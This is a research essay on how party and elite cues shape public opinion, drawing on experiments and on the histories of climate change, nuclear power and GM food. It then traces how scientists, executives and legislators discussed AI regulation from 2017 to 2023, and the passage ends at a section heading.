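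From October 18 to 21, 2025, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,051 American adults online in an experiment for the news outlet POLITICO that tested how much Trump's endorsement affects support for a bill. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary bills. Newsmax (2025) reported that each bill listed only measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, and whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it. The pollsters could then estimate how large a tax increase would cancel out an endorsement.

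The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump supported, but only $27 for one that Republican lawmakers supported without him. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would accept $61 for a bill that Democrats supported. They would back a bill that Trump supported only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month.

Newsmax presented this as proof that Trump's supporters are far more committed than his opponents, willing to pay almost twice as much. It seems to have compared the $65 for supporting one's own leader with the $33 for disliking the other side's. The comparable figures, $65 and $61, are nearly equal. The more notable gap is among Trump voters, for whom Trump's name was worth more than twice as much as the support of the party's lawmakers ($65 versus $27).

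The dollar amounts are not predictions of what people would pay, because the taxes were imaginary and the bills had no content beyond a few numbers. Seb Wride of Public First said the team removed the substance of each policy because, once a politician announces a policy, support for it can't be separated from support for the politician. With so little else to consider, participants may have given the names more weight than they would in a real debate.

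Even so, the figures mean that a large enough personal cost can outweigh a cue. Jessica Piper of POLITICO, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump voters reach 'breaking point' as prices continue to soar*, wrote that Trump's supporters "also have a breaking point." She suggested that his policies might already have pushed voters past it, citing Democratic victories in that November's elections. The experiment can't support that suggestion, because it took place before those elections and measured how people trade taxes against endorsements, not how much they believed Trump's policies were costing them.

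### What happens when people know what a policy does

Cohen's students ignored the contents of a policy once they knew which party supported it. In two experiments published in 2011, John Bullock tested whether people generally do this. His participants read news-style articles about a health care policy, and he varied both the policy and the parties' positions on it. The description of the policy affected people's opinions at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy.

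Bullock's explanation is that people rarely see even a modest description of a policy, but use it when they do. Cohen's students also had a description, so this can't be the full explanation. The near-unanimous parties and strongly partisan students in Cohen's experiments probably account for some of the difference.

Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, also found that cues were weaker on policies whose ideological meaning is obvious than on policies whose meaning is unclear (see also their summary in LSE, 2019). One of the unclear policies was a choice between relying on sales taxes and relying on income taxes. Democrats would follow their party to either side until they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. After that, the party had much less influence on them.

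Most AI policies seem closer to the tax question than to a familiar dispute like gun control. Few voters could say whether a rule requiring companies to report how much computing power they use is liberal or conservative. By this account, a party could lead its supporters to either favor or oppose such a rule, but it would be less able to do so if they were told who gains and who loses.

Information could weaken a cue by telling people what they would otherwise have to guess, or by prompting them to think harder. Tappin and McKay separated these possibilities in two large experiments on American adults. Factual details about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This counts against the idea that people follow parties only because they are too lazy to reason, and it fits Cohen's finding that his students read carefully and still followed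 their party. For advocates, it suggests that explaining a bill is more useful than urging voters to think for themselves.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of the research, offers another reading of the result, which is that some people may use policy details to work out which position fits their social group. For example, someone who learns that a bill restricts large companies can guess that Democrats probably like it. The information then acts as a cue itself and hasn't made the person more independent. The effect of information also varied by issue.

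Advocates usually offer arguments, not neutral facts, and their audience may trust someone who opposes them. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this situation in a 2023 experiment on 4,531 Americans, using 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position from the message. The leader's position often had a bigger effect than the message, but it didn't make people noticeably less receptive to the message.

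Suppose an argument for AI safety testing raises support by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6 (both numbers are invented). People who encounter both end up 2 points less supportive than before. The argument still worked, because support would have fallen by 6 points without it, even though the net drop makes it look like a failure. Many accounts of partisan bias predict that loyal partisans who know their leader's view will dismiss the argument, shrinking its effect toward zero. The experiment found no evidence of that across a wide range of issues.

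In Kertzer and Zeitzoff's foreign policy experiments, learning what ordinary participants thought was enough to change people's opinions, even without an elite cue or policy argument. Friends and colleagues, as well as facts, can therefore limit a party leader's influence on voters.

### When people doubt the party's motives

Robison mainly wanted to know what happens when people suspect that their party took a position to please lobbyists or donors. Participants read a news article, or an excerpt from one, with arguments for and against a proposal. Some saw no party labels, some read that their own party supported the proposal, and some read both this and that lobbying or donations were behind the party's position. In the first experiment, in November 2018, the proposal would have moved American air traffic control from a government agency to a private nonprofit. An analyst in the article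 described campaign donations as "a huge down payment." The other two experiments, in early 2019, concerned state sales and income taxes.

The story about lobbying cut the cue's effect roughly in half, from 8% of the scale to about 4%. Robison set up the experiments to distinguish three explanations of why people follow parties:

- If people follow their party out of loyalty, they should dismiss the accusation and keep following.
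- If they treat the party as a shortcut, they should become more cautious, but less so when the lobbyists are allies or the policy is typical of the party.
- If they above all dislike leaders who serve themselves, they should pull back whoever the lobbyists are and whatever the policy is.

The results fit the last explanation best. Support fell among Democrats even when the pressure came from labor unions, and among Republicans even when it came from companies. It made little difference whether the policy was typical of the party. The accusation barely changed what people thought the policy would do, so they still expected good results but were less willing to support it. Robison also found that people generally followed their party more closely when they read that it had consulted experts and the public, so the drop was not simply a reaction to hearing how the policy was made.

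A fourth experiment, in September 2020, reused the materials of the second, but this time the lobbying story made no clear difference. The cue moved opinion by 12% of the scale without the story and 10% with it. Robison thinks this happened because the experiment took place at the height of a presidential campaign, when people were keener to defend their side, and because many participants already had views about taxes. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the result. When he combined all four experiments, the story still cut the effect by about half.

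Such stories seem easy to tell about AI policy. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in regulation, so a party that sides with them can be accused of selling its position. Opponents of a safety bill can likewise point to wealthy donors who fund AI safety groups. Robison's results suggest that either accusation would reduce a party's influence over its own supporters, probably most between elections.

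### Survey answers and lasting beliefs

In most cue experiments, people give their opinions minutes after seeing the cue, often on the same page. They may no longer hold those opinions a week later. In Zaller's model, the cue could simply be the consideration that is easiest to recall when they answer.

Tappin and Hewitt invited their participants back after three days and asked the same five questions without cues. About half of the original effect remained (48%, with a plausible range from 10% to 84%). To check whether people were simply repeating answers they remembered, the researchers had asked a randomly chosen group for their opinions only in the second survey. The cues affected this group at least as much as the others.

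Alexander Coppock got a less favorable result when he repeated Nicholson's 2012 experiment with endorsements from Obama and McCain. The initial effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and it was gone after ten days. The two findings may not conflict, because an effect that halves every three days would shrink to about a tenth of its original size after ten, too little for most surveys to detect.

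The effects of arguments may last longer than those of cues. Coppock and two colleagues had people read newspaper opinion articles, and about half of the initial effect remained up to a month later. The comparison with cues is loose because the studies used different people and issues. But it suggests that a leader's endorsement could produce a quick jump in the polls that fades, while a good explanation could move fewer people for longer.

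A single exposure in a survey also represents real politics poorly. A president can repeat a position for months, and supporters hear it again from friends and the news, which could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Experiments on famous politicians can also understate the politicians' total influence, because many participants already know their positions. Nicholson's original experiment may have understated influence for this reason.

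Survey answers also look more partisan than people's actual beliefs, perhaps because some people give the answer that supports their side without quite believing it. Bullock and colleagues tested this in 2015 by offering small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, and for answering "don't know." The gap between the parties shrank sharply. No such test exists for opinions, since researchers can't pay people for the correct view of AI regulation, but some of the partisanship in opinion polls probably has the same cause.

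The strongest evidence of real change in opinion comes from outside single-session experiments. Voters in Denmark and Finland responded to actual reforms, and Lenz's panels recorded changes during a campaign. Even these studies rely on what people told an interviewer.

### Conditions that strengthen or weaken a cue

How well a cue works depends on the information people have, their motives, what they stand to lose personally and how strong their existing views are. It also depends on how new the issue is and how united the parties are.

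Parties can influence opinion most on new issues, because people don't yet have settled views. Chong and Mullinix describe citizens as most open to elite influence on unfamiliar policies. In experiments on international issues, Guisinger and Saunders found that unaffiliated experts also have more influence when an issue is new, and that party labels become necessary only once the parties' supporters have divided. But familiarity with an issue only partly protects people from party influence, as the Danish reversals show.

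Strong prior views are a separate limit on cue effects, since people can care a great deal about a fairly new issue. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research by Kevin Arceneaux that found party cues had little effect on attitudes toward abortion. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports a two-wave panel survey that asked people how important an issue was to them before showing them a cue. The more important they said it was, the less the cue changed their views, particularly when the party departed from its usual ideology. This fits Converse's reasoning that when an opinion conflicts with a party loyalty, the less central of the two changes.

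People rely more on party labels and less on the quality of arguments when the two parties take clearly opposite sides. In 2013 experiments on oil drilling and immigration, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus found that participants tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties were not far apart, but followed their own party when the parties were polarized, even if its argument was weaker. Agreement between the parties also has a strong effect. In a 2009 experiment on 4,019 American adults, Berinsky found that changing both parties' stance from united opposition to united support raised support for a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties changed support by 5% to 12%.

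There is less evidence on what happens when a party is split. Cohen and Robison described parties that were nearly unanimous. A divided party presumably sends a weaker signal, because supporters can find a respected figure on either side, but this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. The $65 and $27 figures suggest that Trump voters would mostly side with Trump against Republican lawmakers, although no bill in Newsmax's account had Trump and the lawmakers on opposite sides.

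| Condition | A cue is stronger when | A cue is weaker when | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the issue | Few people have thought about it | People know what each side stands for | Good, but the Danish parties led supporters on familiar issues |
| Strength of prior views | People care little about it | People already consider it important | Fairly good, mostly American |
| Unity of the party | Its leaders agree and the other party opposes them | Its leaders disagree in public | Good on conflict between parties, thin on splits within one |
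| Trust in its motives | It seems to have listened to experts and the public | Lobbyists or donors seem to be behind its position | Three experiments in favor, one without a clear effect |
| Personal stakes | Following costs people nothing | Following costs them money or something else they value | Weak, mainly one poll about imaginary bills |
| Available information | People know only who supports a policy | People know what the policy would do | Strong, although Cohen's students are an exception |

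## What happened with climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified food

Climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food are useful precedents for AI because all three raised technical questions that few people could judge for themselves. American opinion on climate change followed party leaders closely. Opinion on nuclear power responded to elites, but also to accidents and energy shortages. Unease about GM food lasted for decades, although most scientists did not share it and neither party encouraged it much.

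### Climate change

In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. The partisan gap grew to 27 points by 2001 and 44 points by 2016, when 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried. Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017), in *The great divide*, find it puzzling that the gap grew as climate scientists approached a consensus. If people had simply been learning from scientists, supporters of both parties should have become more worried.

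Part of the partisan split over climate change dates from the fall of 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it. An unusually hot summer or a new scientific report would probably not have pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

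Overall concern about climate change has also risen and fallen. In Gallup polls, 26% of Americans worried "a great deal" in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to a Journalist's Resource summary of a study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012). The study, *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain such swings. It combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010, then tested whether the index rose and fell with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, cues from politicians and campaigning by advocacy groups, while allowing for the economy and foreign wars.

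Politicians' cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made more statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans cast more votes against environmental measures. Few voters follow congressional votes, so the votes are presumably a proxy for what Republican politicians were saying. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little.

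Most advocacy had little effect too. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) report one exception, the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which strongly raised concern for about a year. But Al Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, presented the film, so it was also a party cue.

This kind of analysis is good at ruling things out. If droughts and heat waves drove national concern, the index should have risen after them, and it did not. It is much worse at proving that politicians caused the changes, for several reasons:

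- Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 data points, and some of the possible causes changed together. Republican opposition hardened in 2008, just as the financial crisis gave people other things to worry about.
- Politicians may talk about climate change more when they think voters are already worried.
- The results depend on the statistical model. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to theirs, none of the factors had a statistically significant effect. They left this version out of their main results because it can hide real effects when the causes follow trends. That is a defensible choice, but a finding that disappears under a common check deserves less confidence than its frequent citation suggests.
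- An index for the whole country can't show who changed their mind.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked at Republicans in particular. They measured climate skepticism using nearly 200 polls, going back to 1986, and used software to measure which messages about climate change appeared in the news. Skepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, and the association was strongest for cues from Democrats, even among Republican voters. They argue that Republicans became skeptical largely as a backlash against Democratic leaders, which would make climate change a large-scale example of the effect of out-party cues that Nicholson studied.

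Polls and news coverage can't establish cause on their own, so Merkley and Stecula also tested party cues in an experiment on about 3,000 Americans, and saw the results as further support. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans overall. The experiment makes it more plausible that a party label can produce skepticism, but it can't show how much of the gap since the 1990s came from Democratic leaders rather than Republican ones.

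Statements by Democrats raised concern in one analysis and skepticism in another, and both findings can be correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Democratic campaign raises concern by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 3 points among Republicans. If the groups are equally large, national concern rises by 1.5 points. An advocate who looked only at that figure would think the campaign had worked, even though the gap between the groups had grown by 9 points.

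Many environmentalists blame the fossil fuel industry and the skeptics it funded. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on Merkley and Stecula's argument includes a version of this view, in which a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a nervous scientist who speaks in caveats. The two explanations are compatible, since funded skeptics could have supplied the arguments while party leaders told voters which side their party was on.

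*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) offers perhaps the best evidence that elites led opinion, because it compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who took in more political news were more skeptical about climate change, but news made no difference to their beliefs about evolution. Conservatives' climate views also varied with elite rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment. Beliefs about evolution probably come from religious upbringing, so people don't need cues from politicians to form them.

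At first, most people had no comparable intuition about climate change. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes it as a "hard" issue that seemed to require technical expertise but became "easy" for many people once they could answer based on their party identity.

### Nuclear power

Until about 1977, between 70% and 80% of Americans supported nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Cognition*, a research review by two advocates of the technology (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022). By the mid-to-late 1980s, some surveys put support below 40%. Elites were arguing about nuclear power well before the two accidents that seem the obvious explanation for this drop, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986.

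According to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, opponents of nuclear power first publicized doubts about its safety among a minority of experts. News coverage then grew and became more negative, Congress and the courts got involved, and public opinion turned last. Many of the dissenting scientists were biologists rather than nuclear specialists. Barry Commoner, one of the best known, argued about who held power as much as about reactor safety. He told a 1979 rally that electric utilities and oil companies were deciding "whether we get radiation with our power."

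Most experts did not join them. Cohen and Lichter wrote in *Nuclear Power* in the early 1980s that most scientific experts still strongly supported the technology even as public opposition grew. The public was therefore following a minority of elites, and the majority could not stop the opposition.

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied how American news media had framed nuclear power since 1945. In the 1950s and 1960s, coverage treated it mainly as a form of progress, and the national news media paid little attention when the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966. By the late 1970s journalists had other frames, including one about companies that escape public accountability and another about a technology that people could no longer control, and the accident at Three Mile Island fitted both. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes a *Time* cover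 with a picture of the reactor and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare." Gamson and Modigliani thought people combined media frames with personal experience and conversation, and they did not claim that the frames caused the change in opinion.

The Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion quickly. The forum post *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that Americans had favored new nuclear plants by about 60% to 30%, but were evenly split immediately afterward. People didn't need elite cues to see that a meltdown was bad. But earlier American accidents, some of which had killed people, had drawn far less attention, so the event alone can't explain the reaction.

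The post gives several reasons why this accident was different. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a corporate cover-up, had come out less than two weeks earlier. The accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week, and the plant's spokesmen gave reassurances they soon had to withdraw. *Some Social and Political Dimensions of Nuclear Power* (Nelkin, 1981) adds that criticism had been building for a decade and that the accident gave it a focus.

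France is a useful comparison because its parties reacted differently to two nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, French support for nuclear power fell by 19 points, to about 40% by 1990, even though every major party remained in favor. This suggests that the public does not simply follow political elites when they are united.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 had nearly the opposite result. Brouard, Gougou and colleagues found in *A Campaign Effect* (2013) that French support for nuclear power rose from 50% in October 2011 to 66% in May 2012. Party politics had changed. The Socialists were negotiating an alliance with the Greens, who wanted to close all the country's reactors, and President Nicolas Sarkozy used the issue against both parties. He talked about jobs, energy prices and independence rather than accidents.

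Supporters moved toward their parties' positions. In October, the odds of opposing nuclear power were three times lower among supporters of Sarkozy's party than among Socialists, and by May they were five and a half times lower. Supporters of the Left Party, many of whom had not known that their party opposed nuclear power, became more opposed. Green supporters, who already knew their party's position, did not change. The change was larger among people interested in the campaign. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when elites split.

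The French surveys did not follow the same people over time, so some people may have changed party to match their view of nuclear power, rather than changing their view to match their party. That seems unlikely to explain much of a 16-point rise in seven months. A stronger objection is that France was in an economic crisis, which might have made cheap electricity more attractive regardless of what Sarkozy said. If the crisis were the main cause, support should have grown faster among people worried about unemployment or the cost of living. It did not, although it did grow faster among people worried about public debt.

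In the United States, de Kirby and Nordhaus find that long-term swings in support for nuclear power follow worries about energy shortages more than worries about risk, and that people's sense of its usefulness predicts their support better than their sense of its danger. Americans were split 49% to 49% in 2019, and by 2025 Gallup found 61% in favor. Elites had meanwhile begun to present nuclear power differently, which Ainsworth (2026) describes as a shift from a symbol of catastrophic risk to a tool for cutting carbon emissions. Growing demand for electricity could explain the recovery in support just as well as this change in elite messaging.

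### Genetically modified food

Scientists and the public disagree more about GM food than about either of the other issues. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of American adults and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society. Among the scientists, 88% said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, a gap of 51 points. The gap was 37 points on whether humans are the main cause of climate change (87% and 50%) and 20 points on building more nuclear plants (65% and 45%).

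Disagreement over GM food did not follow party lines. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. Federal regulators under presidents of both parties had allowed GM crops onto the market, and neither party made opposition to them part of its identity. According to the elite-led account, public opinion should have drifted toward the experts' view or remained mostly unformed.

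Moral intuition probably explains much of the resistance to GM food. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetic modification of food. Of these opponents, 71% said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. This group was also more disgusted than other opponents by the thought of eating GM food. New safety data can do little to persuade people who would oppose GM food however small the risks.

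Some elites did campaign against GM food, including environmental groups, organic food companies and celebrities, and the public could have picked up its unease from them. But these groups were arguing against regulators, most scientists and a wealthy industry, so the volume of elite messages alone doesn't explain why they were more persuasive. They probably succeeded because their message matched something people already felt about food and nature.

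Unease about genetically modified food was widespread but not very strong. In 2013, William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what information they wanted added to food labels. Only 7% mentioned genetic modification unprompted, but when asked about it directly, 73% said that labels should be mandatory. A politician who saw only the 73% figure would badly overestimate how many votes the issue could win.

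A campaign could also defeat a popular proposal without changing what people thought of GM food. In September 2012, about 61% of California voters supported a ballot measure to require labels. Food and seed companies then outspent its supporters by about five to one, arguing that the rules were badly written and would raise grocery bills, and the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote. Elites influenced the vote on this particular law, but Pew still found underlying unease about GM food in polls years later.

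These findings come from the United States. Opposition to GM food has generally been stronger in Europe, where governments restricted the crops and supermarkets removed the products, so European consumers received different cues.

### How the news decides which elites people hear

Few voters hear a senator or a scientist directly, so a cue usually reaches them only if journalists report it. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that journalists tend to "index" their coverage to official debate, so that the range of views they report is about as wide as the range among people in power. On this view, a dissenting scientist has trouble getting coverage until politicians start to disagree.

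During the French campaign, a dispute among politicians generated nearly as much coverage of nuclear energy in the newspaper *Le Monde* as the Fukushima accident had. Brouard and colleagues counted 131 articles on the subject in March 2011, the month of the accident, and 102 in November 2011, when the news was about party negotiations in France.

Journalists also choose among experts. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite Merkley's analysis of news about several scientific issues, including vaccines and GM food. Journalists covering nuclear power repeatedly gave more weight to marginal disagreements than to what most experts thought. They represented expert opinion on climate change more accurately, yet climate change became the more bitterly partisan issue. Accurate reporting of the science is therefore not enough to prevent polarization when readers also learn from the same stories which party is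 on which side.

Carmichael and colleagues measured concern about climate change separately for Democrats and Republicans from 2001 to 2014. Partisan media coverage strengthened the views of people who shared the outlet's politics, and Republicans became less concerned when liberal outlets covered the subject more. Scientific reports raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans.

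The researchers interpret the Republican result as a "boomerang," in which people reject a message from a hostile source and become more convinced of their own view. But their data are national averages for 54 quarters, and few Republicans watch liberal television. Liberal outlets probably cover climate change most when Democrats are pushing a bill, which is also when conservative outlets and politicians attack it. Republicans may have been responding to their own side's attacks instead.

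### How AI compares

AI has something in common with each case, as the table shows. The entries on moral intuition are the most subjective.

| | Climate change | Nuclear power | GM food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Gradual, and hard to link to a cause | Rare, dramatic accidents | No established harm from eating it | Some individual harms, while catastrophe remains a forecast |
| Early party alignment | None in 1989, strong by 2001 | Weak in the US at first, absent among major French parties until 2011 | None clear in the US | Weak on general support for regulation |
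| Expert agreement | Very high | A majority in favor, with prominent dissenters | Very high | Low on catastrophic risk |
| Moral intuition | Weak at first | Moderate, about contamination and concentrated power | Strong, about nature and purity | Moderate, about replacing people and losing control |
| Did elites lead opinion? | Largely | Partly | Only a little | Disputed |

The entry on party alignment draws on Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. People in every country supported regulating AI, and whether they were on the left or the right made no clear difference to their support. This resembles GM food, but it also resembles climate change in 1989, when a pollster could reasonably have called global warming a bipartisan concern. The lack of a divide in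 an early poll therefore says little about whether one will develop. (An average across seven countries could also conceal a divide in one of them.)

Party leaders went on to fight over the Kyoto treaty and later over climate bills in Congress, whereas GM food never caused a national fight of that size between the parties. AI regulation could easily cause one, and one party adopting AI safety as its own cause might be enough to start it. Costs are less of a problem for AI regulation, however. Serious climate policy can raise the price of fuel and electricity for everyone, which gives its opponents a ready argument. Safety rules for the most powerful AI models would fall directly on a handful of companies, although the companies could argue, as the food industry did in California, that consumers would end up paying.

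Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, because opinion on both seems to depend on how risky people think the technology is. In their survey, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety relative to innovation. They suggest that opinion will change as people experience AI's effects. That would support the bottom-up account, but a one-time survey can't show where people got their sense of risk, and many may have got it from elites.

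Nuclear power is also the closest match to AI on expert disagreement, since in both cases prominent scientists warned of disaster while others dismissed the idea. But most of the anti-nuclear scientists were outsiders to the field, while some of the people warning about AI helped invent it or run the companies that build it. They therefore start with more authority, but people are also more suspicious of their motives.

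A serious AI accident could have an effect like Three Mile Island's, especially if the public already distrusts the companies involved. But a reactor accident has a location, a responsible company and a recognizable danger. If an AI system contributes to a financial crash or a cyberattack, people may argue for months about whether AI was to blame. Elites would have a great deal of influence over what the public believes happened. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* also points out that American politics is more partisan than it was in 1979, so the parties might quickly disagree about how to respond.

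GM food is the best precedent for public concern that lasts without political parties leading it. Like GM food, AI strikes many people as unnatural, comes from large companies they distrust and was introduced without their consent. But GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers gave up nothing noticeable by opposing them, whereas many people choose to use chatbots and find them helpful. If perceived benefits matter as much for AI as they do for nuclear power, everyday use could weaken public concern even if elites never try to reduce it.

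## What elites have told the public about AI

American voters heard warnings about AI from scientists and company heads years before either party took a clear position. Until about 2022 the parties mostly agreed or kept quiet. Since then both have divided internally, so a Republican or Democrat looking for their party's position in the summer of 2026 could find prominent members of it on either side of the debate.

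### The quiet years, 2017 to 2022

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization and that they should regulate it early. Soon afterward Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible. Neither man spoke for a political party. Donald Trump signed an order promoting American leadership in AI in 2019, and Andrew Yang centered his long-shot campaign for the 2020 Democratic nomination on automation, but neither made AI a partisan issue.

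Less visibly, state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied this period with a survey and four case studies. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over one stressing its benefits for innovation.

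The legislators disagreed more about remedies. Democrats chose formal government regulation more often than Republicans did (67% to 38%). They also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Only about 2% of the legislators answered, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample included about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a modest gap between the parties. The large gaps on police use and formal regulation are more reliable than the apparent agreement on everything else.

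Jacobson and colleagues argue that four things can trigger partisan conflict over a new issue: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which established policy area they attach the issue to. Their case studies show each of these triggering conflict.

- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican proposed rules for software that helps decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias and kept one that opened their workings to public inspection. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft it.
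- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied entirely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on insurers' use of AI focused on discrimination. Ten insurance associations opposed it or wanted major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote.
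- **Colorado, 2022.** Some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted to restrict facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed them. Covering schools as well as police helped keep the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

The four cases can't show which trigger matters most, because several triggers changed at once in each. Republicans who distrust the state may also have disliked government facial recognition no matter who testified. And since all four bills became law, the study provides little evidence about how partisanship stops bills from passing. It does make a good case that the same legislators can agree on one AI bill and divide on the next. Advocates therefore have some control over whether their proposal becomes partisan, although avoiding partisanship may mean accepting a weaker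 law, as in Idaho.

Few voters follow state committee hearings, so these debates probably gave the public hardly any cues. Many politicians were looking for guidance themselves. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. Officials of both parties had similar expectations about AI's effects, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

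Republican officials moved toward regulation faster than Democrats did, which is hard to explain by a Republican party line. Elite cue theory usually treats politicians as the source of opinion, but in 2023 most of these officials were probably reacting to AI and the news about it, just as ordinary people were.

### Scientists and company heads

The clearest cues of 2023 came from experts. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands signed it, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Later that month, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from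 the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The extinction statement was nearly ideal as a cue because it was short and alarming, came from people with obvious authority, and had no party label. It also came before AI had the kind of party divide that reduced the influence of unaffiliated experts in Guisinger and Saunders's experiments.

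But other experts contradicted it almost at once. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, called fears of AI threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous." The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that speculation about distant catastrophes distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

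The public quarrel between Hinton and LeCun accurately conveyed that experts disagreed, but it probably gave little sense of how many were both hopeful and worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of the same researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

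Company heads' statements are even harder to interpret. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed licensing the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, while his company continued to build and sell it.

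A warning from someone who profits from a product should be unusually believable because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. People can also take cues from what executives do as well as what they say. Voters may reasonably conclude that Altman and Amodei would stop building AI if they really expected a catastrophe. Those voters may not know the executives' usual answer, which is that less careful companies would carry on without them.

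Most people heard from these experts through the news, which covered much more than extinction. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analyzed American coverage of AI and built a survey experiment around three prominent themes from the previous year: racial bias in decision-making, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their choice of themes suggests that a regular news reader in 2023 had several reasons to worry about AI besides extinction, though it doesn't show that extinction got little attention.

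Racial bias, one of those themes, was also what divided legislators in Illinois and Colorado. Jacobson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that left-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuses by authoritarian governments abroad. Some readers could therefore have picked up a partisan view of AI before party leaders offered one.

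### How the American right divided

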